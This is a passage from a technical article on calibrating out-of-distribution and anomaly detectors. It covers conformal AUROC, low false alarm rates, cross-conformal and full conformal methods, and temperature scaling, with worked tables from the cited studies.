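| Dataset | False discovery rate, 90th percentile: ordinary | Same: corrected | Detection rate: ordinary | Detection rate: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
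| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The correction worked, but it removed more than three quarters of the detections on Digits. The number of calibration samples explains only part of the difference between datasets. Mammography had about 1,800 calibration samples and Shuttle had 2,000, yet the correction removed two thirds of the detections on Mammography and almost none on Shuttle. The isolation forest separates the Shuttle outliers so clearly that their p-values stay low enough to be detected even after the correction.

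### Conformal AUROC

Benchmark results also depend on which ID samples happen to be in the test set. Novello and colleagues apply the same corrections to them. At each threshold $\tau$, they replace the measured false alarm rate with a higher value, the conformal FPR, chosen so that

$$P\big[\,\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) \le \mathrm{FPR}^{+}(\tau) \;\text{ for all } \tau\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here FPR is the actual false alarm rate and FPR⁺ is the corrected one. Plotting the detection rate against the corrected rate shifts the receiver operating characteristic curve to the right, and the area under the new curve is the conformal AUROC. For example, with 1,000 ID test images, the Simes correction at 90% confidence would move a point on the curve from a 5% false alarm rate to about 7%. The correction leaves the detection rates as measured, so it does not account for random variation in the sample of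 OOD images.

They recalculated the results of 18 detectors from OpenOOD with the Monte Carlo correction at 99% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD datasets most similar to it, the seven highest scores were:

| Detector | Ordinary AUROC | Conformal AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.70% | 89.69% | 1.01 |
| ViM | 88.51% | 87.42% | 1.09 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.68% | 86.56% | 1.12 |
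| Softmax with temperature scaling | 87.65% | 86.55% | 1.10 |
| OpenMax | 87.20% | 85.95% | 1.25 |
| Energy score | 86.93% | 85.90% | 1.03 |
| Largest logit | 86.86% | 85.81% | 1.05 |

Most losses across the three ID datasets were between one and two percentage points. Novello and colleagues consider this significant because new methods often beat the previous best by a fraction of a point. The third to seventh detectors in the table are within 0.82 points of one another, which is less than the loss for any of them.

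Those five detectors aren't necessarily tied. The correction limits the error in each AUROC separately, but doesn't directly limit the error in the difference between two. All the detectors scored the same images, so an unusually hard set of ID images would probably lower all their results together. The losses are also similar, and the correction doesn't change the order of the 18 detectors on this benchmark. Deciding whether one detector is better than another would require a test of the difference between their AUROCs.

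The loss is also larger than the likely error. With about 9,000 ID test images and an AUROC of 90.7%, the choice of images contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points. The conformal AUROC is a full point lower because it allows for errors at every threshold with 99% confidence. Novello and colleagues caution that corrected values are "not necessarily better approximations" of the true ones. They intend the corrected values for uses such as safety certification, where overstating a detector's performance is worse than understating it.

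The correction matters more on small datasets. Many test sets in ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark, are much smaller than OpenOOD's. At 95% confidence, the correction lowered the AUROC of an isolation forest from 78% to 72% on the Donors dataset, from 90% to 77% on Fraud and from 70% to 54% on Hepatitis. A lead of a few points on a dataset like Hepatitis is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

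### Very low false alarm rates

A busy system may need a false alarm rate far below 5%. A detector that checks a million transactions a day would raise 50,000 false alarms at 5%, and 100 at 0.01%. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) tested such a low rate on 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The detector was an ordinary classifier trained on examples of fraud, but its thresholds were set using only legitimate transactions. Setting them is therefore the same problem as setting thresholds for OOD detection.

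Berlin trained the classifier on 30% of the data, calibrated it on 59,706 other legitimate transactions and tested it on a further 139,315:

| Intended false alarm rate | Rate on held-out transactions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% |
| 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% |

At the lowest target, 0.01%, the detector flagged 13 of the 139,315 legitimate transactions, close to the expected number of about 14. This was partly luck, because only about six calibration scores were above the threshold, so a typical error would be around 40% of the target. Thirteen false alarms are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, since they are consistent with any rate from 0.0050% to 0.0160% at 95% confidence.

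To plan a calibration set, Berlin recommends

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 \alpha}$$

where $r$ is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence. For an error of up to a quarter of the target, $r = 0.25$. The next table compares this rule with two lower requirements. One is the p-value floor. The other is the smallest set for which a threshold at the highest calibration score keeps the false alarm rate within the target with 90% confidence, which requires $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.1$.

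| Target | p-value floor | Within the target, 90% confidence | Within a quarter of the target, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 1,280 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 23,025 | 640,000 |

Berlin's calibration set was large enough for the first two requirements at a 0.01% target but had less than a tenth of the samples needed for the third. A more refined formula would not compensate for the missing samples. Berlin tried refining its estimate of the false alarm rate at each rank. With 50,000 samples and a 0.1% target, this changed the estimate by only 0.6%, while the sampling error was about 28%.

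Tied scores can raise the lowest nonzero false-positive rate that a threshold can achieve. Berlin gives an example in which 24 of the 59,706 legitimate transactions share the highest score. Any threshold then flags either none of them or at least 24, so the measured rate is either 0 or at least 0.04%. More calibration data would not help unless the detector also gave finer scores.

### Dividing a fixed budget

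The number of calibration samples needed does not depend on the size of the whole dataset. An engineer can therefore choose that number from the target rate first, then divide the remaining samples between training and testing. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* follows this pattern in its experiments. Of the samples available for training and calibration, it uses a third for calibration, up to a maximum of 2,000. That was about 1,100 of 3,357 samples on Digits, the smallest dataset, and 2,000 of 143,024 (1.4%) on Cover, the largest.

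Holding back 2,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for calibration would take 4% of the training data and give a 5% false alarm rate with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. How the slightly smaller training set would affect detection is harder to predict, because it depends on the network and the score. Khosla and Gangadharaiah, for example, lost very little by holding out a third of their validation messages.

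Calibration and test samples serve different purposes. More calibration samples bring the actual false alarm rate closer to the target, while more test samples only measure it more precisely. With $n$ calibration samples and $m$ ID test samples, the gap between the measured rate and the target has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

For a 5% target and 1,000 samples in each set, this is about one percentage point, so a measured rate of 6.5% would not be a reason to suspect a fault in the method. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) similarly notes that when p-values for held-out normal data are plotted, small departures from a uniform distribution are sampling noise and do not break the guarantee.

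To find out whether the actual rate is acceptable, the engineer should instead put a confidence interval around the measured rate, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend and Berlin does. A larger test set makes this interval narrower, and Berlin's test set was more than twice the size of the calibration set. That split left only 30% of the data for training. Berlin's detector was a simple logistic regression, and a deep network would probably lose more from so little training data.

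After testing, an engineer can set a final threshold using the calibration and test samples together. If each set had 1,000 samples, this would reduce the standard deviation of the actual false alarm rate from 0.7 to 0.5 percentage points. However, the earlier test result would not apply exactly to the new threshold, and no unused samples would remain to test that threshold. If the dataset is too small even for this, cross-validation can use each sample for both training and calibration, in different rounds.

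## Can the same samples serve for both training and calibration?

An engineer with few ID samples can use each of them for both training and calibration. The simplest methods train several models and score each sample only with models that did not train on it. These methods take more computation than a single split and lose the exact false alarm guarantee. Full conformal prediction keeps the guarantee by training on the new input as well, which usually means refitting the detector for every input.

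Suppose the engineer has 200 ID samples. Using 100 for training and 100 for calibration trains the detector on only half the data, and no p-value can be lower than 1/101. Using 180 for training and 20 for calibration produces a better detector but raises the smallest possible p-value to 1/21, or 4.8%. As noted earlier, such coarse p-values can prevent the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from flagging just a few inputs. *Cross-conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes a 2:1 split between training and calibration as the most standard, but the best split depends on how quickly the detector improves with more data.

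### Scoring each sample with a model that has not seen it

Vovk's method, cross-conformal prediction, borrows the folds of cross-validation. With ten folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 200 samples into ten folds of 20.
2. For each fold, fit a model to the other 180 samples and use it to score the 20 in the fold.
3. Score the new input with all ten models.
4. Count the ID samples that score at least as high as the new input under the same model, and turn the count into a p-value.

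Writing $S_{-i}$ for the score from a model that did not train on sample $x_i$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of samples with } S_{-i}(x_i) \ge S_{-i}(x_{\text{new}})}{n+1}$$

All 200 samples count towards the rank, so the smallest p-value is 1/201. The price is ten model fits instead of one.

Leave-one-out, also called the jackknife, makes every sample its own fold. It needs 200 fits, each on 199 samples.

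The bootstrap version draws 200 samples with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. It repeats the draw, say 100 times, and fits a model to each one. About 37 of the 100 models are therefore fitted without any given sample, and the median of their scores for that sample is its "out-of-bag" score. For comparison, the new input is given the median of its scores from the same models. The engineer chooses the number of fits, which does not grow with the dataset.

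### Why the exact guarantee is lost

The ranking argument requires the new input and the ID samples to be interchangeable. They are not interchangeable here, because every ID sample was in the training data for some of the models and the new input was in none of it. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) therefore treat the resulting p-values as approximations and check them by experiment in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*.

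A weaker limit still holds for leave-one-out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the comparisons as games between the new input and each ID sample, which leads to a counting argument. Each pair among the 201 samples is scored by a hypothetical model trained on the other 199, and the sample with the higher score wins. At a 5% target, the detector flags the new input if it loses at most nine of its 200 games.

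Suppose $s$ of the 201 samples each lose at most nine games. They play $s(s-1)/2$ games among themselves, and each game has at least one loser (both lose if they tie). Then $s(s-1)/2 \le 9s$, so $s$ is at most 19. An ID input is equally likely to be any of the 201 samples if the order of the training samples does not affect the fit. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 19/201, or 9.5%, which is nearly twice the target.

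The limit for ten folds is looser. Each fold gives a valid p-value from 20 calibration samples, and the combined p-value is roughly the average of the ten. An average of valid p-values need not be valid, but *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (2019) cites a result that doubling the average makes it valid. When folds are small, the average can be noticeably higher than the combined p-value. A combined p-value of 10/201, just under 5%, corresponds to an average of 19/210, or 9.0%, and doubling that gives a provable limit of about 18%. With 2,000 samples in ten folds, the limit would be about 11%.

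Actual false alarm rates are often much closer to the target. Vovk tested the method on a spam filter with 3,600 training emails and 1,001 test emails, and the error rates closely matched the intended ones. If the model depends heavily on chance, the p-values can even be too cautious, because the ten folds produce somewhat different p-values and averaging these pulls extreme values towards the middle.

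But this is not guaranteed, and *Cross-conformal e-prediction* (Vovk, 2020) notes that violations sometimes occur in experiments. Vovk replaces p-values with e-values to solve this. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for ID inputs, so a large one is evidence that an input is OOD. Flagging inputs with e-values of at least 20 limits false alarms to 5%. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so this limit still holds when the folds are combined by averaging.

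### Measured gains on small and large datasets

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared the methods on eight anomaly detection datasets. They used half of each dataset's normal samples for training and calibration. The split method divided that half equally between training and calibration, while the other methods used all of it for both. About 10% of the test inputs were anomalies, and they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

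These are the average detection rates with an isolation forest. Hennhöfer and Preisach ran leave-one-out only on the small datasets because of its cost:

| Dataset | Total samples | Split | Ten folds | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 2.7% | 41.2% | 44.2% | 34.5% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| WDBC | 367 | 23.2% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 18.8% |
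| Breast | 683 | 22.0% | 56.1% | 57.4% | 52.3% |
| Musk | 3,062 | 8.1% | 0.3% | – | 10.2% |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 54.4% | 58.2% | – | 56.9% |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 39.4% | 38.9% | – | 40.0% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 3.6% | 4.9% | – | 5.8% |

On WBC, the split method had at most 55 calibration samples, so no p-value could be lower than 1/56, or 1.8%. That is often too high to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Using ten folds helped a nearest-neighbour detector even more, raising its detection rate from 7.2% to 58.6% on WBC and from 34.7% to 73.9% on Breast.

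The differences between the three resampling methods are less certain. Results on WBC varied so much across the 25 random draws of training data that each average has a standard error of about six or seven percentage points.

The advantage mostly disappears on the larger datasets, where even the split method has hundreds of calibration samples. Halving the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.05% makes little difference if the anomalies' p-values are well above that. On the Musk dataset, using ten folds did much worse than the split method. An isolation forest builds its trees at random, so the models may be unstable enough that averaging over them makes the method too cautious.

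The false discovery rate stayed under control in these experiments. Its average exceeded 10% in only two cases across the three detectors and eight datasets. Both cases used the bootstrap and had an average of 10.4%, which is within random variation.

### Why it helps to keep the fold models

All the results in the table come from versions that keep every fold model and run each new input through them. Another version fits one more model to all the samples, uses it to score new inputs and discards the fold models, so the engineer has only one model to store and run.

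The drawback is that this version compares scores from different models. If the final model tends to give higher scores than the fold models did, ID inputs will look unusual. Hennhöfer and Preisach saw this happen once, with the detector INNE, an ensemble of nearest-neighbour models. On the Musk dataset, the bootstrap version that didn't keep its models had a false discovery rate of 18.9%, compared with 7.6% for the version that did. The mismatch may have arisen because the final model trained on all the samples, while each bootstrap model saw only about 63% of them.

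The choice between the two versions of leave-one-out makes little difference for a stable detector. The nearest-neighbour detector had the same average results with both versions on all four small datasets. Removing one sample changes a new input's score only if that sample is among the input's nearest neighbours.

### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction restores the symmetry by including the new input in the training data. The engineer adds it to the 200 ID samples, fits the detector to all 201, scores them and finds the new input's rank. If the new input is ID and the order of the samples does not affect the fit, every rank is equally likely. This holds even if the detector overfits badly, because it overfits all 201 samples in the same way.

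The guarantee is again exact, but the score must still distinguish OOD inputs. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 would match each of the 201 samples with itself, at distance 0, so every p-value would be 1. Excluding these self-matches solves the problem, because an isolated OOD input is then far from its nearest neighbour.

With 200 ID samples and a 5% target, the methods compare as follows, assuming that the resampling methods keep their models:

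| Method | Model fits | Samples in each fit | Smallest p-value | Guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 100/100 | 1 | 100 | 1/101 | 5% |
| Ten folds | 10 | 180 | 1/201 | 18% |
| Leave-one-out | 200 | 199 | 1/201 | 9.5% |
| Bootstrap, 100 models | 100 | about 127 different ones | 1/201 | none from Hennhöfer and Preisach |
| Full conformal | 1 per new input | 201 | 1/201 | 5% |

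Full conformal prediction fits a new model for every input, so screening 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 fits. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) reduces this number by fitting one model to the ID samples and the whole batch of new inputs together. Any OOD inputs in the batch then become training data, so the detector may learn to treat them as normal. Fitting a separate model for each input allows more flexible training but requires more fits. If each sample must also be scored by a model that left it out, then with 200 ID samples and 100 new inputs, fitting to the whole batch takes 300 fits, while fitting separately for each input takes more than 20,000.

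They control the false discovery rate with e-values. Suppose 20 of the 100 new inputs and three of the 200 ID samples score above some cut-off. Each of those 20 inputs gets an e-value of 201/(1 + 3) = 50.25, and the other inputs get 0. The e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can flag $k$ of $m$ inputs if their e-values are all at least $m/(\alpha k)$, where $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate. With a 10% target, this threshold is 100/(0.1 × 20) = 50, so the procedure flags all 20.

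With one shared model, ordinary p-values lead to the same decisions. With separate models, each p-value is valid on its own, but the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee no longer applies when they are used together, and Lee, Popov and Ren construct a case in which it fails. The e-values remain valid, even if the method picks the most promising of several detectors for each input.

In simulations with 150 ID samples in 50 dimensions, full conformal prediction had a higher detection rate than split methods that trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the samples. This was true for both isolation forests and one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the training data.

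They also tested it on prompts written to make language models misbehave, with 2,000 harmless prompts as the ID samples. Each test batch had 80 harmless and 20 malicious prompts. The method chose among 12 combinations of text embeddings (which turn each prompt into a list of numbers) and isolation forests. It generally detected more malicious prompts than the split method did with the best combination picked in hindsight. Refitting was practical because the embeddings came from existing models, so only the isolation forests had to be refitted.

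### Refitting only the last stage

The same shortcut applies to image detectors that use a network's features. The engineer keeps the network fixed and refits only the lightweight stage on top, such as the stored neighbours or the Gaussian.

Leave-one-out then costs almost nothing. For a nearest-neighbour score, it just means skipping each image's match with itself. For a Mahalanobis score with a single class, a formula converts each sample's ordinary score $S_i$ into the score it would get from a Gaussian fitted without it:

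$$S_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{n^2(n-2)\,S_i}{(n-1)\left[(n-1)^2 - n\,S_i\right]}$$

In the earlier example with 128 features and 500 training points, a threshold of 151 gave a false alarm rate of 81% instead of 5%. The formula raises the threshold to 217, which is what held-out points would have given, so no points need to be set aside.

Leave-one-out corrects the bias from fitting the Gaussian but not the bias from training the network on the same images. Suppose memorisation gives the features of new images 20% more variance around the mean than those of the training images. With 128 Gaussian features and 50,000 training images, leave-one-out would then give a false alarm rate of about 45% at a 5% target. Full conformal prediction on frozen features has the same weakness, because it includes the new image when fitting the Gaussian, but the network was trained without it.

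Refitting the last stage is therefore safe if the network never trained on the ID samples, as in Rippel and colleagues' inspection experiment.

Otherwise, the engineer would have to retrain the network itself. Ten folds would require training ten networks and running every new image through all of them. Leave-one-out on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would require 50,000 networks, which would take up about 5 terabytes at 100 megabytes each. The benefit would also be small, because holding out 2,000 of those images for calibration removes only 4% of the training data.

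### Reusing early-stopping samples

A researcher training a large network may already use held-out samples for early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals during training and keeping the version with the lowest loss on those samples. Calibrating on the same samples breaks exchangeability, because they influenced the choice of version and the new input did not.

*Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping* (Liang, Zhou and Sesia, 2023) applies the idea behind full conformal prediction to choosing among saved versions of a network. For each new input, the method adds the input's loss to the total for the held-out samples and picks the saved version with the lowest sum. It then scores the held-out samples and the new input with that version and computes the usual p-value. The guarantee is exact, and the network trains only once.

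The method has to keep the saved versions and run each new input through all of them. Liang and colleagues suggest about 100 versions, which would take 10 gigabytes for ResNet-50.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with cats as ID data, the other nine classes as outliers and a 10% target for false alarms. Their method trained on 75% of the images and used the rest for both early stopping and calibration. The comparison with separate sets used 50% for training and 25% for each of the other jobs. The detection rates were:

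| Total images | Reuse with the new input included | Reuse without correction | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29.6% | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 33.7% |
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.4% |

All three had average false alarm rates of 10% or lower. The network had trained on images of the other nine classes, so the detection rates do not measure how well it would recognise unfamiliar classes.

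Using the same samples to choose a network and calibrate it, without correction, worked as well as the valid method. Choosing one of a few dozen saved networks gives the calibration samples far less influence than training on them would. Khosla and Gangadharaiah's softmax detector was also unaffected when they set its threshold on messages already used for tuning.

Liang and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the false alarm rate for uncorrected reuse. With 100 saved versions, 1,000 held-out samples and a 10% target, that limit is about 15%. They recommend their own method if storage permits, and consider uncorrected reuse a reasonable fallback if it does not.

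## What does classifier calibration teach about choosing calibration data?

Researchers also need samples to fit a correction to a classifier's probabilities. In their experience, the classifier's training samples are a poor choice because fitting the correction to them can make an overconfident classifier even more overconfident. Samples used only to choose among trained models usually do little harm if the correction has few parameters. The same reasoning applies to OOD detectors, but a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities can still be a poor detector.

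### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

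Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. An invented example with 100 images:

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3 |
| 80% to 100% | 50 | 94% | 80% | 14 points | 7 |

The ECE is 10%. The classifier is overconfident, with an average confidence of 78% but only 68 correct answers.

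A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidences don't help tell likely mistakes from safe answers. If the classifier gave all 100 images a confidence of 68%, for example, its ECE would be zero. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks calibration methods by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. This score gets worse when a method discards information that separates mistakes from correct answers.

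### Three ways to correct probabilities

Platt scaling, from 1999, is the oldest of the three. For a classifier with two classes and a raw score $z$ for the positive class, it learns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression doesn't assume this S-shaped curve. It takes the classifier's probabilities $p_i$ and finds the non-decreasing step function $f$ that minimises

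$$\sum_i \big(f(p_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for positive samples and 0 for negative ones. Suppose five samples, in order of increasing $p_i$, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them and outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With more than two classes, users can fit one curve per class and rescale the results to sum to 1.

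Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Raising $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence and reducing it below 1 raises the confidence, but the predicted class stays the same. The best $T$ minimises the average log loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class.

### Why training samples give the wrong temperature

For an image with correct class $y$ and logits $z_j$, the log loss at temperature $T$ is

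$$\ell(T) = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-(z_y-z_j)/T}\Big)$$

If the classifier gets the image right, $z_y$ is larger than every other logit, so lowering $T$ shrinks every term in the sum, and the loss approaches zero as $T$ does. If the classifier gets every sample right, the average loss also falls as $T$ does, so fitting pushes the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 100%.

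Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove this result and show that a single misclassified sample keeps the best temperature above zero, because that sample's loss grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero.

A simple case shows how much the choice of samples matters. Suppose there are two classes and the logits always differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. If the classifier gets a share $a$ of the fitting samples right, the loss is lowest when the confidence equals $a$, which requires

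$$T = \frac{4}{\log\big(a/(1-a)\big)}$$

Suppose also that the classifier is right on 90% of new images:

| Samples used to fit $T$ | Accuracy on them | Temperature | Confidence on new images | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | – | 1 | 98.2% | 90% |
| Held-out images | 90% | 1.82 | 90% | 90% |
| Training images, nearly all memorised | 99.9% | 0.58 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Training images, all memorised | 100% | approaches 0 | approaches 100% | 90% |

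The classifier needed a temperature above 1, but fitting it on the training images gave one below 1. Platt scaling and isotonic regression have the same problem. If the training scores separate the two classes perfectly, Platt's $a$ grows without limit and isotonic regression gives every training sample a probability of 0 or 1.

Guo and colleagues explain why this happens to large networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. They found that a 110-layer ResNet's log loss on CIFAR-100 test images rose late in training, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

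A classifier may also make no mistakes on a small held-out set. With 98% accuracy, it gets all 50 images in a held-out set right about 36% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \ge 1$, so that the correction can never raise the confidence, or smoothing the fit slightly.

### From Platt to current practice

According to Mattei and Loureiro, Platt fitted his curve to the training set and softened the labels to compensate. In the two-class example with all training images memorised, treating each label as 99% certain would give a temperature of 0.87 instead of zero, but the correct temperature is 1.82.

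In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan introduced histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. In 2002, they applied isotonic regression to classifiers. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that every method they reviewed needs a held-out validation set, which can be the same set used to tune the classifier's settings. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

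Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) also reuse the tuning data. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, they fit a temperature to the validation set after every training epoch and keep the version of the network with the lowest validation loss after this correction. They found that a network's calibration and its ability to distinguish classes are best at different epochs, so it makes sense to choose the epoch at which the network best distinguishes classes and correct its calibration afterwards. They consider temperature scaling robust to overfitting because it has only one parameter.

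*CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. For its tabular datasets, it similarly uses the model settings with the best validation score, then fits the calibration methods to validation predictions.

### One parameter or a flexible curve

The amount of calibration data needed depends on the method. These are some of the ECE values that Guo and colleagues measured on test data:

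| Dataset and network | Fitting samples per class | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 500 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 50 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | about 14 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 25 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% | did not converge |
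| Movie reviews in five classes, TreeLSTM | about 220 | 6.7% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits. For $K$ classes it has $K(K+1)$ parameters, which is 110 for CIFAR-10 but 10,100 for CIFAR-100. Fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images left the network worse calibrated than before, so a correction can overfit the held-out data used to fit it.

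Isotonic regression matched temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and did better on the movie reviews, where each class had hundreds of samples. With 50 or fewer samples per class, it did much worse. Each curve it fits can have many steps, and a step fitted to only a few samples is unreliable.

The penalties used in fitting a method matter as well as its number of parameters. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues tested a version of matrix scaling that has the usual number of parameters but adds penalties that depend on the numbers of samples and classes. On image datasets with several classes, it won close to 95% of its comparisons with other methods, while ordinary matrix scaling did little better than temperature scaling overall. Smooth curves also beat step functions. On ImageNet, isotonic regression, which fits a step function, gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

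If there are too few samples to hold any out, the engineer can use cross-validation, as with detectors. Each fold's classifier makes predictions on the samples it did not train on. The engineer fits one temperature to all these predictions and uses it to calibrate a final classifier trained on every sample. Alternatively, the engineer can calibrate each fold's classifier on its own held-out fold and average the classifiers' probabilities.

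Using a single final classifier has the same drawback as discarding a detector's fold models. The final classifier has trained on more data and is probably slightly more accurate, so a temperature fitted to the fold classifiers may be slightly too high for it. Neither version is likely to be worth the extra training runs for a large network, because fitting a single temperature takes few held-out samples.

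### JUCAL's case for reusing validation data

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, rely on reused validation data for a correction with two parameters. Their method applies to ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks. One constant, $c_1$, is an ordinary temperature. The other, $c_2$, increases or decreases the disagreement between the networks. If $f_m$ is the logit vector of network $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average over all $M$ networks, the corrected probabilities are

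$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

Setting both constants to 1 leaves the ensemble unchanged. JUCAL picks the pair with the lowest log loss on the validation set.

In the main experiments, Heiss and colleagues used text classifiers that other researchers had already trained. For each of 12 datasets, they built an ensemble by greedy search, making 50 picks from at most 125 candidates and each time adding the network that most reduced the validation loss. They then fitted JUCAL's two constants to the same validation samples and measured the result on a separate test set.

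They argue that this reuse was good enough because JUCAL still beat the alternatives. For the 50-pick ensembles, it lowered the average test loss on all 12 datasets. On a full-size set of news articles, for example, the loss was 0.154 without correction, 0.151 with temperature scaling and 0.142 with JUCAL. The gain was under 0.1% on two datasets, but the fitted constants never did worse than leaving both at 1. Severe overfitting to the validation samples would probably have raised the test loss.

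These results only compare correction methods, so they don't show whether fresh samples would have given better constants. The greedy search favours ensembles that, with both constants equal to 1, happen to do well on the validation samples. Reusing those samples may therefore pull the fitted constants towards 1 and make the correction too small.

The validation sets were also large, with between 5,000 and 112,000 samples. For the smaller versions of the datasets, they were larger than the training sets. The reduced set of film reviews, for instance, had 2,000 training samples and 5,000 validation samples. An engineer with a few hundred validation samples, or with a correction that has hundreds of parameters, can't assume that reuse would be as harmless.

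Heiss and colleagues do require a new calibration set of unseen samples to turn JUCAL's probabilities into conformal prediction sets with a valid guarantee. They also suggest fitting JUCAL to out-of-bag predictions in future, so that engineers would not have to set aside separate samples for the constants.

### When the test data are harder

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) studies what happens when the distributions differ. In that paper, "OOD" refers to images that look different from the training images but show the same classes, so each image still has a correct label.

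They define a dataset's difficulty as the number of images the classifier gets wrong divided by the number it gets right. For a ResNet-152, their ImageNet calibration set had a difficulty of 0.27, or 79% accuracy. They selected images from it to build easier and harder calibration sets, then measured the ECE on ordinary ImageNet test images. Both temperature scaling and a method that fits smooth curves generally worked well when the calibration set's difficulty was close to the original 0.27 and worse when it was far from it.

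In the two-class example, an accuracy of 90% required a temperature of 1.82. If the classifier is right on only 60% of the shifted images and the logits still differ by 4, those images need a temperature of 9.9. With a temperature of 1.82, its answers on them would still have a confidence of 90%, although only 60% are right.

Matching difficulty isn't always enough. If the logits of the shifted images differed by 2 instead of 4, the best temperature would be 4.9 at the same 60% accuracy. Zou and colleagues varied difficulty by selecting images according to whether the classifier was right, but a real shift can also change the logits.

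To fix this, they fit a second correction to a deliberately hard calibration set, which by default has ten wrong answers for every right one. They then mix the two corrections, weighting the ordinary one by the average confidence on the test images divided by the average confidence on the calibration images. The method needs a batch of test images but no labels, and it generally improved calibration on shifted images. It depends on the classifier becoming less confident as images get harder, which an overconfident network may not do.

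*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a fitted temperature is highly specific to one dataset and each new dataset needs its own.

### From calibrated probabilities to OOD scores

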